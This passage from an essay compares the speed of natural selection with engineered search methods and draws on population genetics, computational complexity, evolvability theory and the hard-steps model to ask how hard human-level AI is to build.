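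More important for the comparison with evolution, gradient descent had already trained all these models on huge amounts of text before anyone started making variants. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model from scratch without gradients. It reached a slightly lower error than a comparison model trained by gradient descent on batches of the same size (3.40 bits per byte of text against 3.58), though the two networks also had different designs. But it needed a population of 1,048,576 and about 180 times as many hours of processor time. A population of two did much worse. Sarkar and colleagues reasonably present this as a way to use more computing when data is scarce, but it also suggests that random variation needs a lot of computing when the search has to start from nothing, as evolution did.

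### Language models as a source of variants

An evolutionary algorithm can replace random mutations with changes chosen because they seem likely to help. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, does this to search for computer programs. It keeps a collection of scored programs, gives a language model some of the good ones and asks for a change that might improve them. It then runs the new program, scores it automatically and adds it to the collection if the score is high enough.

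AlphaEvolve selects among programs much as any evolutionary algorithm does, but its variants come from a language model that has learned from a large share of published code. Random edits usually break a program, while a language model's edits often make sense. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. DeepMind's researchers got worse results when they removed the evolutionary loop, and also when they used only a smaller language model, so both parts of the method contribute.

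AlphaEvolve's language model doesn't change during a search. TTT-Discover, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere released in January 2026, keeps training its model during the search, using the scores of the model's own proposals. It improved on AlphaEvolve's result for a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets. Gradient descent is thus part of the evolutionary loop, improving the model that generates the variants.

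A model proposes every change in these systems, so it would be odd to count them as evidence for evolution over directed design. They do show that generating many candidates and keeping the best is still useful even when the generator is very good.

### The case for using evolution anyway

Some researchers think engineers should use evolution much more. The roboticists Josh Bongard and Hod Lipson have argued that it is extremely hard for people to design a machine that adapts by itself, and that an evolutionary algorithm needs fewer assumptions about what the machine should look like. It can change the body along with the controller, while most robot learning improves the controller of an existing body. In 2000 Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved simple crawling machines in simulation, printed the best ones in plastic and added the motors by hand. Many moved as they had in simulation.

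Evolution can also find clever designs that a person might miss. In one experiment, a robot with a heavy battery pack hanging from its body swung hand over hand along a beam. The evolved controllers swung the pack forward before each change of grip, so its weight helped carry the robot along. Bongard and Lipson also used evolution to help robots cope with damage.

In *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, Nitschke and Eiben propose evolving physical robots that would be assembled automatically from a digital genome, learn basic skills during an "infancy", and reproduce only if they succeed. They expect this to run orders of magnitude faster than natural evolution, partly because it can reuse parts that engineers have already designed. They also want all reproduction to take place in one central facility, so that people can stop it by shutting the facility down. The obstacle is manufacturing, since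 3D printers at the time could produce only very simple working robots.

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue, more radically, that a search can fail because it pursues its goal directly. In their experiment, simulated robots tried to find their way through mazes. The ordinary version of the algorithm favoured controllers that ended up closer to the exit, so robots that went into dead ends near the exit scored better than robots that set off on the longer route to it. This version solved the harder maze in 3 of 40 runs.

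In the other version, the algorithm ignored the exit. It favoured controllers that finished far from where earlier controllers had finished:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_j)$$

Here $x$ is where the robot ends up, and $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest end points from the current population and an archive of earlier ones. Once the algorithm had filled the dead ends, sending more robots into them gained nothing, so it tried other places. This version, called novelty search, solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs.

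Novelty search did succeed in the maze, but its success depended on having a small space of behaviours to explore. Each robot's behaviour was described by its end point, which is two numbers. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could be novel by wandering off in any direction, and novelty search mostly failed too. Someone also has to choose what counts as different. If novelty meant a new pattern of wheel speeds, the algorithm could produce new patterns forever without a robot getting near the exit.

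The lesson applies more to narrow scores than to goals in general. An engineer who accepts only designs that raise a single score can't keep a prototype that does worse for now. Stanley and Lehman extend the argument to human invention in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. Early electronic computers depended on vacuum tubes, for example, but the people who developed the tubes weren't trying to build computers.

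### Where design is slow

Most of the large speed-ups above come from software, where a trial takes a fraction of a second. Physical tests run in real time. Testing whether a robot's knee joint lasts 10,000 hours would take about 14 months of running day and night. A hundred robots running for 100 hours each would total the same number of hours and reveal many early faults, but none of their joints would have run for more than 100 hours. Pooling experience therefore helps much less with ageing than with learning to walk. Engineers can speed up wear with heavier loads or higher temperatures, but then they have to assume that the joint will fail in the same way under normal use.

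Simulation avoids the wait if it is accurate enough, but it often isn't, and a controller that works in simulation does worse on the physical machine. Roboticists call this the simulation-to-reality gap. It arises partly because a search will exploit any simulator error that raises the score. If the simulated sensors have no noise, for example, a controller may come to depend on differences in their readings that are too small for a real sensor to detect. Fast gaits are especially risky because a running robot has to control its centre of mass closely. A small error in the simulated weights of its parts can make the real robot fall when it runs, though it might stay upright at a slow walk. A more powerful search can make the problem worse because it is better at finding the simulator's errors.

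Engineers can narrow the gap between simulation and reality by varying the friction, weights and sensor noise in the simulation, so that only controllers that tolerate the variation do well. They can also alternate between simulation and tests on the real robot, using the tests to correct the simulator. The four-legged robot that learned to walk in 20 minutes shows that the gap is manageable for some kinds of walking. It's harder to close for soft objects, mud or worn parts, which are difficult to simulate. Nitschke and Eiben would avoid the gap by evolving robots in the real world, though trials there are slow. They describe a project that combines physical and simulated populations to regain some of the speed.

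Testing for robustness also multiplies the number of trials. If ten conditions matter, such as slope, lighting and load, and each has three settings, every design has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations to test. Engineers can test a sample of them, but the sample may miss a combination that makes the robot fall.

Directed search is hardest to apply when nobody can score the goal. AlphaEvolve needs a test that a computer can run, and gradient descent needs an error to reduce. Burden and colleagues say roboticists lack good measures of robustness, so it isn't clear what a fast search for a robust robot should maximise. Natural selection works without anyone defining a measure or anticipating the hazards, because animals that cope badly with ice, infection or a broken leg leave fewer offspring.

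## How fast natural selection works as a search

The speed of natural selection depends on how a single helpful mutation spreads and how many can spread at once. Population geneticists worked out the first in the 1920s and have argued about the second ever since.

### One helpful mutation

The selection coefficient, $s$, measures how much a mutation helps. If $s = 0.01$, carriers leave on average 1% more offspring than everyone else. $N$ is the number of breeding individuals. Humans have two copies of each gene, so a new mutation starts as one copy among $2N$.

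Most helpful mutations disappear, because luck matters far more than a 1% advantage while there are only a few carriers. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* puts the chance of losing a new mutation in its very first generation at about 37%. To find the chance $\pi$ that the mutation establishes itself for good, suppose each copy leaves a random number of copies that averages $1+s$. The mutation dies out only if the line from every one of those copies dies out, which for the usual random (Poisson) distribution means

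$$1 - \pi = e^{-(1+s)\pi}$$

When $s$ is small, the solution is $\pi \approx 2s$, which is J. B. S. Haldane's formula. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* tests it with 200,000 simulation runs for each value of $s$ in a population of 250,000. The formula was accurate for small $s$ and too high for large $s$. It is also too high for species in which a few parents produce most of the young. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* corrects for this by dividing $2s$ by the variance in the number of offspring.

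Once the mutation is common enough for luck to average out, the ratio of mutant to ordinary copies grows by a factor of $1+s$ each generation. It has to climb from about $1/2N$ to about $2N$, so the time to fixation, when every individual carries the mutation, is

$$t \approx \frac{\ln (2N)^2}{s} = \frac{2\ln(2N)}{s}$$

For $s = 0.01$ and $N = 10{,}000$, the mutation has a 2% chance of establishing itself and then takes about 2,000 generations to spread, or about 50,000 years in humans. A mutation with no effect would have a 1 in 20,000 chance, so a 1% advantage raises the chance 400-fold.

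The wait for a helpful mutation to appear can be much longer than the time it takes to spread. A given letter of human DNA changes very roughly once in every 100 million times that a parent passes it on. With 20,000 copies in the population, that letter changes about once every 5,000 generations. If 49 out of 50 such changes die out, one that lasts appears after about 250,000 generations, or six million years. (An advantage that many different mutations could provide would appear much sooner.) In a population a thousand times larger, the wait shrinks to 250 generations, while the spread takes only about 70% longer.

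### How many at once

In 1957 Haldane argued that selection can spread a mutation only if some individuals die, or fail to reproduce, because they lack it. *Substitution load revisited* calculates that in a species with one copy of each gene, a mutation that starts at a frequency of $p_0$ requires such deaths totaling about $-\ln p_0$ times the population size. For $p_0 = 1/10{,}000$, that is about nine times the population. The strength of selection hardly affects the total, since stronger selection kills more individuals per generation but finishes sooner. For species with two copies, Haldane used a higher total of 30 times the population, assumed that selection could remove a tenth of each generation, and arrived at about one substitution every 300 generations. *Substitution load revisited* argues that this limit is less strict because a high proportion of deaths can be selective.

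Motoo Kimura restated the limit in terms of information in 1961. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so spreading a variant from frequency $p_0$ to the whole population adds $\log_2(1/p_0)$ bits. Kimura estimated that selection adds about 0.29 bits per generation. Assuming one generation a year, he calculated that the most complex living animals have accumulated around $10^8$ bits, or about 12 megabytes, through selection since the Cambrian period began about 500 million years ago.

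*Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives a simple intuition for a limit of this size. If two parents have 16 children and two of the children survive to breed, that one-in-eight survival rate amounts to three bits of selection. If half the children survive, it amounts to one bit.

The physicist David MacKay got a very different answer in a textbook chapter on why sex exists. In his model a genome is a row of $G$ switches, and fitness is the number of switches in the right position. Recombination shuffles parents' genes in their children. Without it, the population gains at most about one bit per generation, and two good mutations in different individuals have to compete because no child can inherit both. With recombination, the gain can reach the order of $\sqrt{G}$ bits per generation.

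The square root comes from the standard deviation of the number of correct switches. If a million switches are set at random, the number in the right position averages 500,000, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{G}/2 = 500$. If only the better half of the population breeds, the parents score about 0.8 standard deviations above average, which is about 400 more correct switches. Recombination passes the parents' average on to their children and spreads the scores out again, so each death in the next round also removes hundreds of bad settings.

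This requires strong assumptions. The switches must contribute to fitness separately and equally, and parents must pass them on independently. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* also assumes random mating and perfect selection, in which every individual in the fitter half outbreeds everyone in the less fit half. In nature, neighbouring genes on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, accidents such as lightning strikes kill fit individuals as well as unfit ones, and the effect of one gene often depends on others.

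Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on how the genes combine. They define the information in a population as the degree to which selection has made its state differ from what chance would have produced. The most it can grow in one generation is

$$\Delta D \le k N C$$

where $C$ measures how much fitness varies within the population, and $k$ is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones when selection acts on both parents. If the variance in relative fitness is 0.01 and $N = 10{,}000$, the limit comes to about 144 bits per generation. It is a ceiling, so the actual gain could be far lower.

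Hledík and colleagues also explain why the older limits were so much stricter. Kimura, and later Robert Worden, treated evolution as deterministic, with selection forcing each outcome. Selection that only slightly shifts the odds at many places in the genome can yield up to $N$ times as much information as deterministic selection for the same variation in fitness. In one of their simulations, 40 individuals with 1,000 genes each maintained 88 bits with a fitness variance of only 0.0017, and each gene held less than a tenth of a bit.

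The human and chimpanzee lineages separated roughly 250,000 generations ago. At one bit per generation, selection would have added about 30 kilobytes of information to the human genome since then, and even at 144 bits, only 4.5 megabytes. That information would have to cover changes to immunity, diet and skin as well as the brain.

### The eye

The best-known estimate of how long a complex organ takes to evolve comes from *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (1994), by Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger. They started with a flat patch of light-sensitive cells between a transparent protective layer and a layer of dark pigment. The patch sinks into a cup, the opening narrows, and a lens forms in it. Each change lets the eye make out finer detail, so selection could favour every step.

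Nilsson and Pelger broke the sequence into steps that each changed some length, width or protein density by 1%. It took 1,829 steps, which multiply to a total change of $1.01^{1829} \approx 80$ million. To convert steps into generations they used a standard formula from animal breeding, in which the change per generation is the product of heritability, the intensity of selection and the amount of variation. They chose values of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.01, all meant to be on the low side:

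$$0.5 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.00005$$

At a change of 0.005% per generation, the number of generations is $\ln(80{,}000{,}000)/0.00005$, or about 364,000. Small aquatic animals often breed once a year, so the sequence would take less than 400,000 years. It could have run more than a thousand times in succession since the Cambrian.

*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this was a theoretical model, though people often call it a computer simulation. It assumes that light-sensitive cells, pigment and the proteins for a lens already exist, and that useful variation never runs out. It leaves out the nerves and brain circuits that interpret the image, and the muscles that aim the eye. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* describes a later tool for varying the model's assumptions. Its preliminary results support the original estimate, though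 its makers warn that modelling only the eye's geometry may be a limitation.

The eye model can fit its changes into 364,000 generations because a trait like the depth of a cup depends on many genes, and selection can shift the frequencies of all of them together. If mutations with a 1% advantage had to spread one after another, at 2,000 generations each, only about 180 could spread in that time. The speed of natural selection therefore depends mostly on how well it can make many changes in parallel.

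### A logarithm if genes act separately

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, answer people who think evolution had too little time. Suppose that evolution has to improve $L$ genes, and that in each round of mutation any one gene has a chance of $1/K$ of improving. If all $L$ had to improve in the same round, the wait would be around $K^L$ rounds. But selection keeps each improvement while the others are still missing, as in a word-guessing game where the player keeps every correct letter. A fraction $1/K$ of the remaining letters comes right in each round, so after $r$ rounds about $L(1-1/K)^r$ are still wrong. That falls to one when

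$$r \approx \frac{\ln L}{\ln\!\left(\frac{K}{K-1}\right)} \approx K \ln L$$

With 20,000 genes and $K = 40$, the search takes about 390 rounds, although there are about $10^{32{,}041}$ possible words. Doubling the number of genes adds only 28 rounds.

Wilf and Ewens got $K = 40$ by assuming a million births a year, which produces about 250 new mutations per gene, of which one in 10,000 helps. Each round is therefore a year, and the model improves every gene in the genome in 390 years, which is obviously too fast. They acknowledge that many helpful mutations die out. If only 2% become established, $K$ rises to 2,000 and the total time to about 20,000 years. The model also omits the time mutations take to spread and the deaths that selection requires. If each substitution requires deaths equal to nine times the population, and a tenth of each generation can be spared, 20,000 separate substitutions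 would take nearly two million generations. In MacKay's model, they would take hundreds of generations. The argument therefore defeats the objection that evolution needed astronomical amounts of time, but it doesn't establish how much time evolution did need.

The more basic objection is that genes interact. A mutation may help only if another gene has already changed. Until that happens, the guesser can't know that the letter is correct. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, study the opposite extreme, in which selection gives no guidance until the population finds a sequence that works. Suppose a gene of 1,000 letters is only 10 letters away from the target. A random mutation has a 99% chance of hitting a letter that was already right and about a 0.3% chance of correcting a wrong one, so the sequence tends to drift away from the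 target. The expected time to reach the target grows exponentially with the length of the gene, unless the target is so broad that a random sequence would nearly qualify.

Evolution can find a target in reasonable time if it repeatedly starts close to it. Running many independent searches doesn't help if they all start far away, and recombination can't turn an exponential search time into a manageable one. Genomes often duplicate genes by accident, and a spare copy of a working gene may be only a few mutations from a new function. Most copies drift away from that function, but Chatterjee and colleagues prove that with a steady supply of them, one will probably reach it in reasonable time. On this view, evolution can solve a new problem efficiently if it has already solved a similar one. That would make the earliest innovations the slowest, and engineers who copy animals don't have to repeat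 the search for them.

### Peaks that no search can reach

Real fitness landscapes lie between the word game and blind drift. Sewall Wright assumed that selection would carry a species quickly to the nearest peak, even if a higher one lay elsewhere. Artem Kaznatcheev showed in *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019) that this assumption can be false.

Some of his example landscapes have a single peak and a short uphill route to it from every starting point. But a mutation can help in one genetic background and harm in another, so choosing the best mutation at each step can lead to a much longer route. In an example with six genes, the peak is two mutations away, but a population that always adopts the fittest available mutant takes 14 steps to get there. With $2n$ genes, it takes $2^{n+1} - 2$ steps. At one step per second, a population with 120 genes would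 take longer than the age of the universe.

On more rugged landscapes, the search is hard whatever the rule for choosing mutations. Kaznatcheev shows that, if a conjecture about computation that most computer scientists accept is true, no evolutionary process can always find even a local peak in reasonable time. This includes processes that cross valleys or use a model of the landscape. The limit would also apply to engineers, since the result covers every efficient algorithm. An engineer with a good map could take the two-step route in the six-gene example, but a better search method would not be enough on the hardest landscapes.

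Whether a landscape is hard depends on the pattern of interactions. If no mutation ever switches between helpful and harmful, any uphill path reaches the peak in at most $n$ steps, and *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (2024) also gives a limit of $n(n+1)/2$ steps when pairs of interacting genes form a tree, with no loops. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) stresses that the order of improvements doesn't matter in the tree case. The newest result comes from Kaznatcheev (2026), in *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter*. It concerns genomes in which every interaction involves at least one of $k$ "hub" genes. A population that always adopts the fittest mutant then reaches a peak within

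$$2^{2k}(n-k+1) \text{ steps}$$

With 1,000 genes and three hubs, that is about 64,000 steps. With 40 hubs, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path takes more than 70 trillion steps. Engineers have an advantage here because, unlike animals, they can often choose to build machines from modules with few interactions.

These are worst cases, and nobody knows how common they are in nature. Kaznatcheev cites two yeast genes. Researchers tested 981 single mutations of one gene and found none that improved it, so it seems to be at a peak. They tested 207 mutations of the other and found two clear improvements, although the gene is ancient and selection has had plenty of time to find them. He also cites the long-running experiment with *E. coli* bacteria, whose fitness keeps rising, but ever more slowly.

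But an animal can work well without reaching a fitness peak. Even on the hard rugged landscapes, if the fittest mutant takes over each time, a population fairly quickly reaches a point where no single mutation would raise fitness by more than a small percentage. Only the final refinements take an extremely long time. So the theory is better at explaining why evolution never finishes than at showing that good designs take a long time.

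### What can evolve and what can be learned

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave a precise version of the claim that undirected search is weaker. In Valiant's theory of evolvability, each situation $x$ has a best response $f(x)$, either $+1$ or $-1$, such as fleeing or staying put. The genes give the organism some rule $r$, and its performance is the average of $r(x)f(x)$ over the situations it meets:

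$$\text{Perf}(r) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x)\,f(x)\,]$$

An organism's performance is 1 if it always responds correctly, 0 if it does no better than chance and $-1$ if it is always wrong. In each generation the organism produces a limited number of variants, and each is tested in a limited number of situations. A variant that does noticeably better than the organism takes over. If there is none, one that does about equally well takes over. A type of behaviour is evolvable if this process gets close to perfect performance with numbers of generations, variants and tests that grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

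Valiant compared evolution with learning from examples, which he had defined in the 1980s. A learner sees situations with the correct responses and must find a rule that is probably almost right. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) explains that everything evolvable is learnable, because a learner with examples can score the variants itself and so imitate evolution.

Some rules that can be learned from examples can't be found efficiently by natural selection. Suppose the correct response depends on whether an odd number of certain switches are on, but nobody knows which of 100 switches count. There are about $10^{30}$ possible sets of switches. A learner with slightly more than 100 random examples can find the right set by solving a system of linear equations. An evolving organism gets only an overall score for its rule. Every wrong rule, even one that is wrong about a single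 switch, is correct exactly half the time, so selection can't favor rules that are nearly right, and the right one has to arise by chance.

Vitaly Feldman later identified exactly which types of behaviour can evolve in Valiant's model. According to *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020), a type of behaviour is evolvable if and only if a learner could acquire it by asking only how well rules it chooses correlate with the right answer. *Weak Evolvability Equals Strong Evolvability* (2009) states that such learners are strictly weaker than those that may ask about other statistics, which are in turn weaker than those that see individual examples. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) reports that the equivalence between evolvability and this kind of learning still holds if the best response changes gradually over time.

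The model allows evolution any efficient procedure for generating variants, however contrived, which makes the limits more convincing. But only some kinds of directed design escape them. Gradient descent on averages over many examples also does poorly on the switch problem, for much the same reason. And evolution can produce animals that learn within a lifetime what no genome could have acquired directly. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* argues that several theories of how thinking could be computationally easy leave the hard work to evolution, for which it is equally hard. Evolution's task would be easier if it only had to select for general problem-solving ability.

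### What this does to each side

In the eye model, 364,000 years was enough for the geometry of a good eye to evolve. That is less than a tenth of one percent of the 500 million years used as a measure of difficulty in the argument from evolutionary time. For much of the remaining time, useful mutations had not yet appeared, or selection was preserving existing designs or improving other traits. If selection needed only 364,000 years, engineers would have to work about 7,000 times faster than evolution to match it in 50 years, compared with ten million times faster if it needed all 500 million. Nobody has a comparable estimate for running or healing, which involve many more interacting parts.

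Natural selection is slow mainly per generation, which weakens the argument, common among supporters of directed design, that it is a blind and wasteful search. A large sexual population can test and combine improvements in thousands of genes at once, and under favourable assumptions it gains information far faster than the old limits allowed. Engineers can beat natural selection most easily where they can see why a design failed or predict how its parts will interact. They often can't yet do either for a robot that must cope with mud, wear and a damaged leg.

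## What the evolution of human intelligence shows about building it

In the 1976 paper that McCarthy criticised, Moravec argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. He thought the natural examples should make engineers confident of matching them "in short order".

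The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, put the argument more formally:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence, without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, then we can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.
3. Therefore we can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

Almost nobody in this debate disputes the first premise. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, give two defenses of the second. One is that intelligence can't be an extremely hard problem if a blind process solved it, so engineers will probably solve it too, by whatever method. The other is that engineers could rerun evolution on fast computers. Both assume that evolution was reasonably likely to succeed. The first defense also requires some independent confidence in engineers, and someone with enough of it doesn't need the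 argument from evolution.

The argument gives an upper bound on how hard it is to build intelligence. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, notes that people have achieved things evolution never did, such as supersonic flight and nuclear fission. If planning usually makes a search much faster, then a problem that evolution could solve should be well within our reach. But the bound is only useful if evolution didn't get extraordinarily lucky.

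### Observers always find that intelligence evolved

Evolution may have produced human intelligence only through extreme luck. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which only one life-bearing planet in $10^{1000}$ ever produces human-level intelligence. The inhabitants of that planet would still find, as we do, that evolution had produced their ancestors. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because nobody can observe the planets where intelligence failed to evolve.

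Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so the existence of bats is evidence that it isn't so hard. But we could never have found ourselves on a planet without intelligence, so its existence here doesn't give us the same evidence that it is easy to evolve.

How much our own existence counts as evidence depends on a question that philosophers haven't settled. Suppose there are a million planets with life, and two hypotheses seem equally likely to begin with:

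- **Easy:** intelligence evolves on one such planet in 10, so 100,000 planets have observers.
- **Hard:** intelligence evolves on one such planet in 100,000, so 10 planets have observers.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which might be humans or all evolved intelligent beings. On either hypothesis, every evolved intelligent being lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so you were certain to find that it evolved on yours, and the odds stay at 1 to 1.

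The *self-indication assumption* adds that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do. In practice you multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers in your situation. If every inhabited planet has about the same number, the odds become

$$\frac{P(\text{Easy})}{P(\text{Hard})} = \frac{0.5 \times 100{,}000}{0.5 \times 10} = 10{,}000$$

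You would get the same answer if you ignored the selection effect and treated Earth as a planet picked at random from the million. So the self-indication assumption fully restores the evolutionary argument, but under the self-sampling assumption, the fact that we evolved does not by itself support it.

Shulman motivates self-indication with a radio show that flips a coin, then calls one number from the directory if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. Someone who gets a call should suspect tails. But the assumption has implications that are hard to accept. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence favoured the one-in-$10^{1000}$ hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false. A believer who gave any chance to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us would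 also have to be certain that it does.

However, self-indication doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Intelligence took 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and we see no aliens. If it evolved quickly and everywhere, fewer observers would find themselves on an old planet with no aliens in sight.

Anyone who accepts self-indication hardly needs to look at biology to reject extreme difficulty. Everyone else needs evidence that the selection effect can't explain.

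### Intelligence outside the human line

One source of such evidence is convergent evolution, in which similar abilities evolve independently in separate lineages. Observers must find that every innovation they depend on evolved at least once among their ancestors, but they need not find that it also evolved in other lineages. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. If it seems equally likely beforehand that 1% or 100% of planets like ours have it, then finding it on Earth makes the 100% hypothesis 100 times as likely as the 1% hypothesis, even under the self-sampling assumption.

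The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nonetheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Elephants and crows, whose lineages separated from ours about 100 million and 300 million years ago respectively, also use tools. So evolving a fairly clever animal from one with a worm's nervous system probably didn't take astronomical luck.

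Shulman and Bostrom admit several gaps in this reply. Octopus intelligence may rest on methods that don't extend to human-level thought, much as a chess program can't be developed into a general reasoner. The common ancestor may also have had some rare feature that made later brains possible. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but always with light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Luck could also have played a part after the lineages separated. If large brains only became worthwhile on land after an asteroid killed off most dinosaurs, then crows, elephants and humans all owe their intelligence partly to the same accident, so they aren't really independent cases.

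The fact that only our own lineage has covered the distance between a crow's intelligence and a person's may not mean that it is hard to cover. The first species to develop technology tends to take over the planet, and humans have already driven many other species extinct. Observers would therefore usually find no other species as intelligent as themselves, whether or not one would have evolved in time.

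### The hard-steps model

The other evidence comes from timing. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time humans took to evolve was within a factor of two or so of the Sun's main lifetime. He could see no reason for the two to be similar. If intelligence usually evolved much faster than that, we should find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took about that long, the match would be a coincidence. But if it usually took far longer than any star lasts, it would have evolved on only a few planets, often late in the time available. Carter concluded that intelligent life is rare.

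He proposed that evolution had to get through a few "hard steps", each so improbable that it would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. Nearly every planet fails to complete them. On the few that succeed, all $n$ steps must fit into the habitable window, which has length $T$. Because each step was about equally unlikely at every moment, all possible timings in the right order are about equally likely. The steps therefore fall like $n$ random points on a line of length $T$, which cut it into $n+1$ pieces of equal average length:

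$$\text{average gap} = \frac{T}{n+1} \qquad \text{average time of step } m = \frac{mT}{n+1}$$

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, applies the hard steps model to humans. Carter had assumed a much longer habitable life for the Earth than later estimates gave. Watson takes a window of 5.7 billion years and supposes that humans, the last step, appeared 80% of the way through it. Setting $n/(n+1) = 0.8$ gives $n = 4$ steps, with an average gap of $5.7/5 = 1.14$ billion years. The steps then come on average at 1.1, 2.3, 3.4 and 4.6 billion years, the last of which is about now.

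The gaps between steps don't depend on how hard each step was. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. If the burglar has only an hour and we hear only about successes, the three hardest locks all seem to take about a quarter of an hour. Even a lock that takes a million years on average would look the same. So we can't tell from even spacing whether the steps were somewhat unlikely or nearly impossible.

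The timing does limit how many hard steps there were. The chance that $n$ random points all fall in the first 80% of the window is $0.8^n$, which is 21% for seven steps, about 1% for 20, and about one in five billion for 100. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that luck can't have sped up human evolution uniformly over the past few billion years, because that would have taken hundreds or thousands of hard steps. They also infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. This suggests there were few obstacles between an ape's brain and ours, but even one would be enough to sustain the objection if it were hard enough.

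How hard intelligence is to build depends heavily on which steps in its evolution were hard. The candidates researchers propose most often are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. As Shulman points out, engineers don't need to design multicellular life, because they already have computers. If the hard steps were all in cell biology, intelligence could be extremely rare in the universe and still fairly easy to build.

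### Whether the Earth set the pace

Mills and colleagues, who argue that environmental windows controlled the timing of human origins, concede that the usual candidates for hard steps fit the hard-steps model well. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the formula predicts 0.95 billion for five steps in Watson's window. But the candidates are somewhat more evenly spaced than random points should be. Gaps between random points should vary by about 0.8 billion years, and these vary by only 0.2 to 0.4 billion, perhaps because researchers have looked for well-spaced candidates.

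The main reason to think these steps were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations. Other lineages may have made the same transition and then died out without leaving recognisable fossils. A single-celled amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 90 to 140 million years ago, separately from the ancestors of plants. Biologists know of only three such species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that photosynthetic structures had been acquired twice. Alternatively, the first lineage to succeed may have filled the available niche and kept later ones out. It may also have destroyed the conditions it started in, as photosynthetic life did when it filled the air with oxygen.

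The late arrival of humans then needs another explanation, and Mills and colleagues emphasise oxygen. Judging by the highest human settlements, people can't live permanently with less than about 53 to 59% of the present level. The atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. Carter had written that it was hard to think of a reason for our arrival to be "greatly delayed", and the late rise in oxygen would be one. Mills and colleagues claim only to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have refuted it.

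Their point changes the estimated number of hard steps even for someone who accepts the hard-steps model. If the window for intelligent land animals opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years, humans appeared 29% of the way through. Three hard steps would all happen that early only about 2% of the time, so there were probably no more than one or two after oxygen reached roughly its present level.

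Watson replies partly by building delays into the model. A hard step may start a change that takes the planet hundreds of millions of years to complete, during which the next step can't happen. With delays totalling 1.5 billion years, the best fit for the number of steps falls from four to between two and three. He still considers oxygen-producing photosynthesis a good candidate for a hard step. If it was a lucky accident, the long wait for oxygen began with luck, and the environment alone doesn't explain our arrival. Astronomers could eventually test the disagreement between Watson and Mills, because many planets with life should develop oxygen-rich atmospheres if there are no hard steps, but almost none should on Watson's view.

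The dispute over photosynthesis matters for estimating how common life like ours is, but it matters less for AI because neither answer would make a mind any harder to design.

### How much computing evolution did

Evolution might have been likely to succeed and yet have needed more searching than engineers could ever afford. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on forecasting advanced AI, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put a number on this. She estimated how many operations it would take to match everything that animals' nervous systems have done since neurons first appeared. An operation here is one arithmetic step of a computer. The estimate has three factors:

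- Neurons have existed for about a billion years, or $3 \times 10^{16}$ seconds.
- About $10^{21}$ animals with neurons were alive at any moment, most of them tiny worms.
- Each did the equivalent of about $10^4$ operations per second, a plausible figure for a worm with 302 neurons and several thousand connections.

$$10^{21} \times 10^{4} \times 3 \times 10^{16} = 3 \times 10^{41}$$

The factors are too rough to justify keeping the 3, and the usual figure is $10^{41}$. Cotra treated it as a cautious, high estimate of the computation that training a transformative AI system might take, and gave it only about a tenth of the weight in her forecast.

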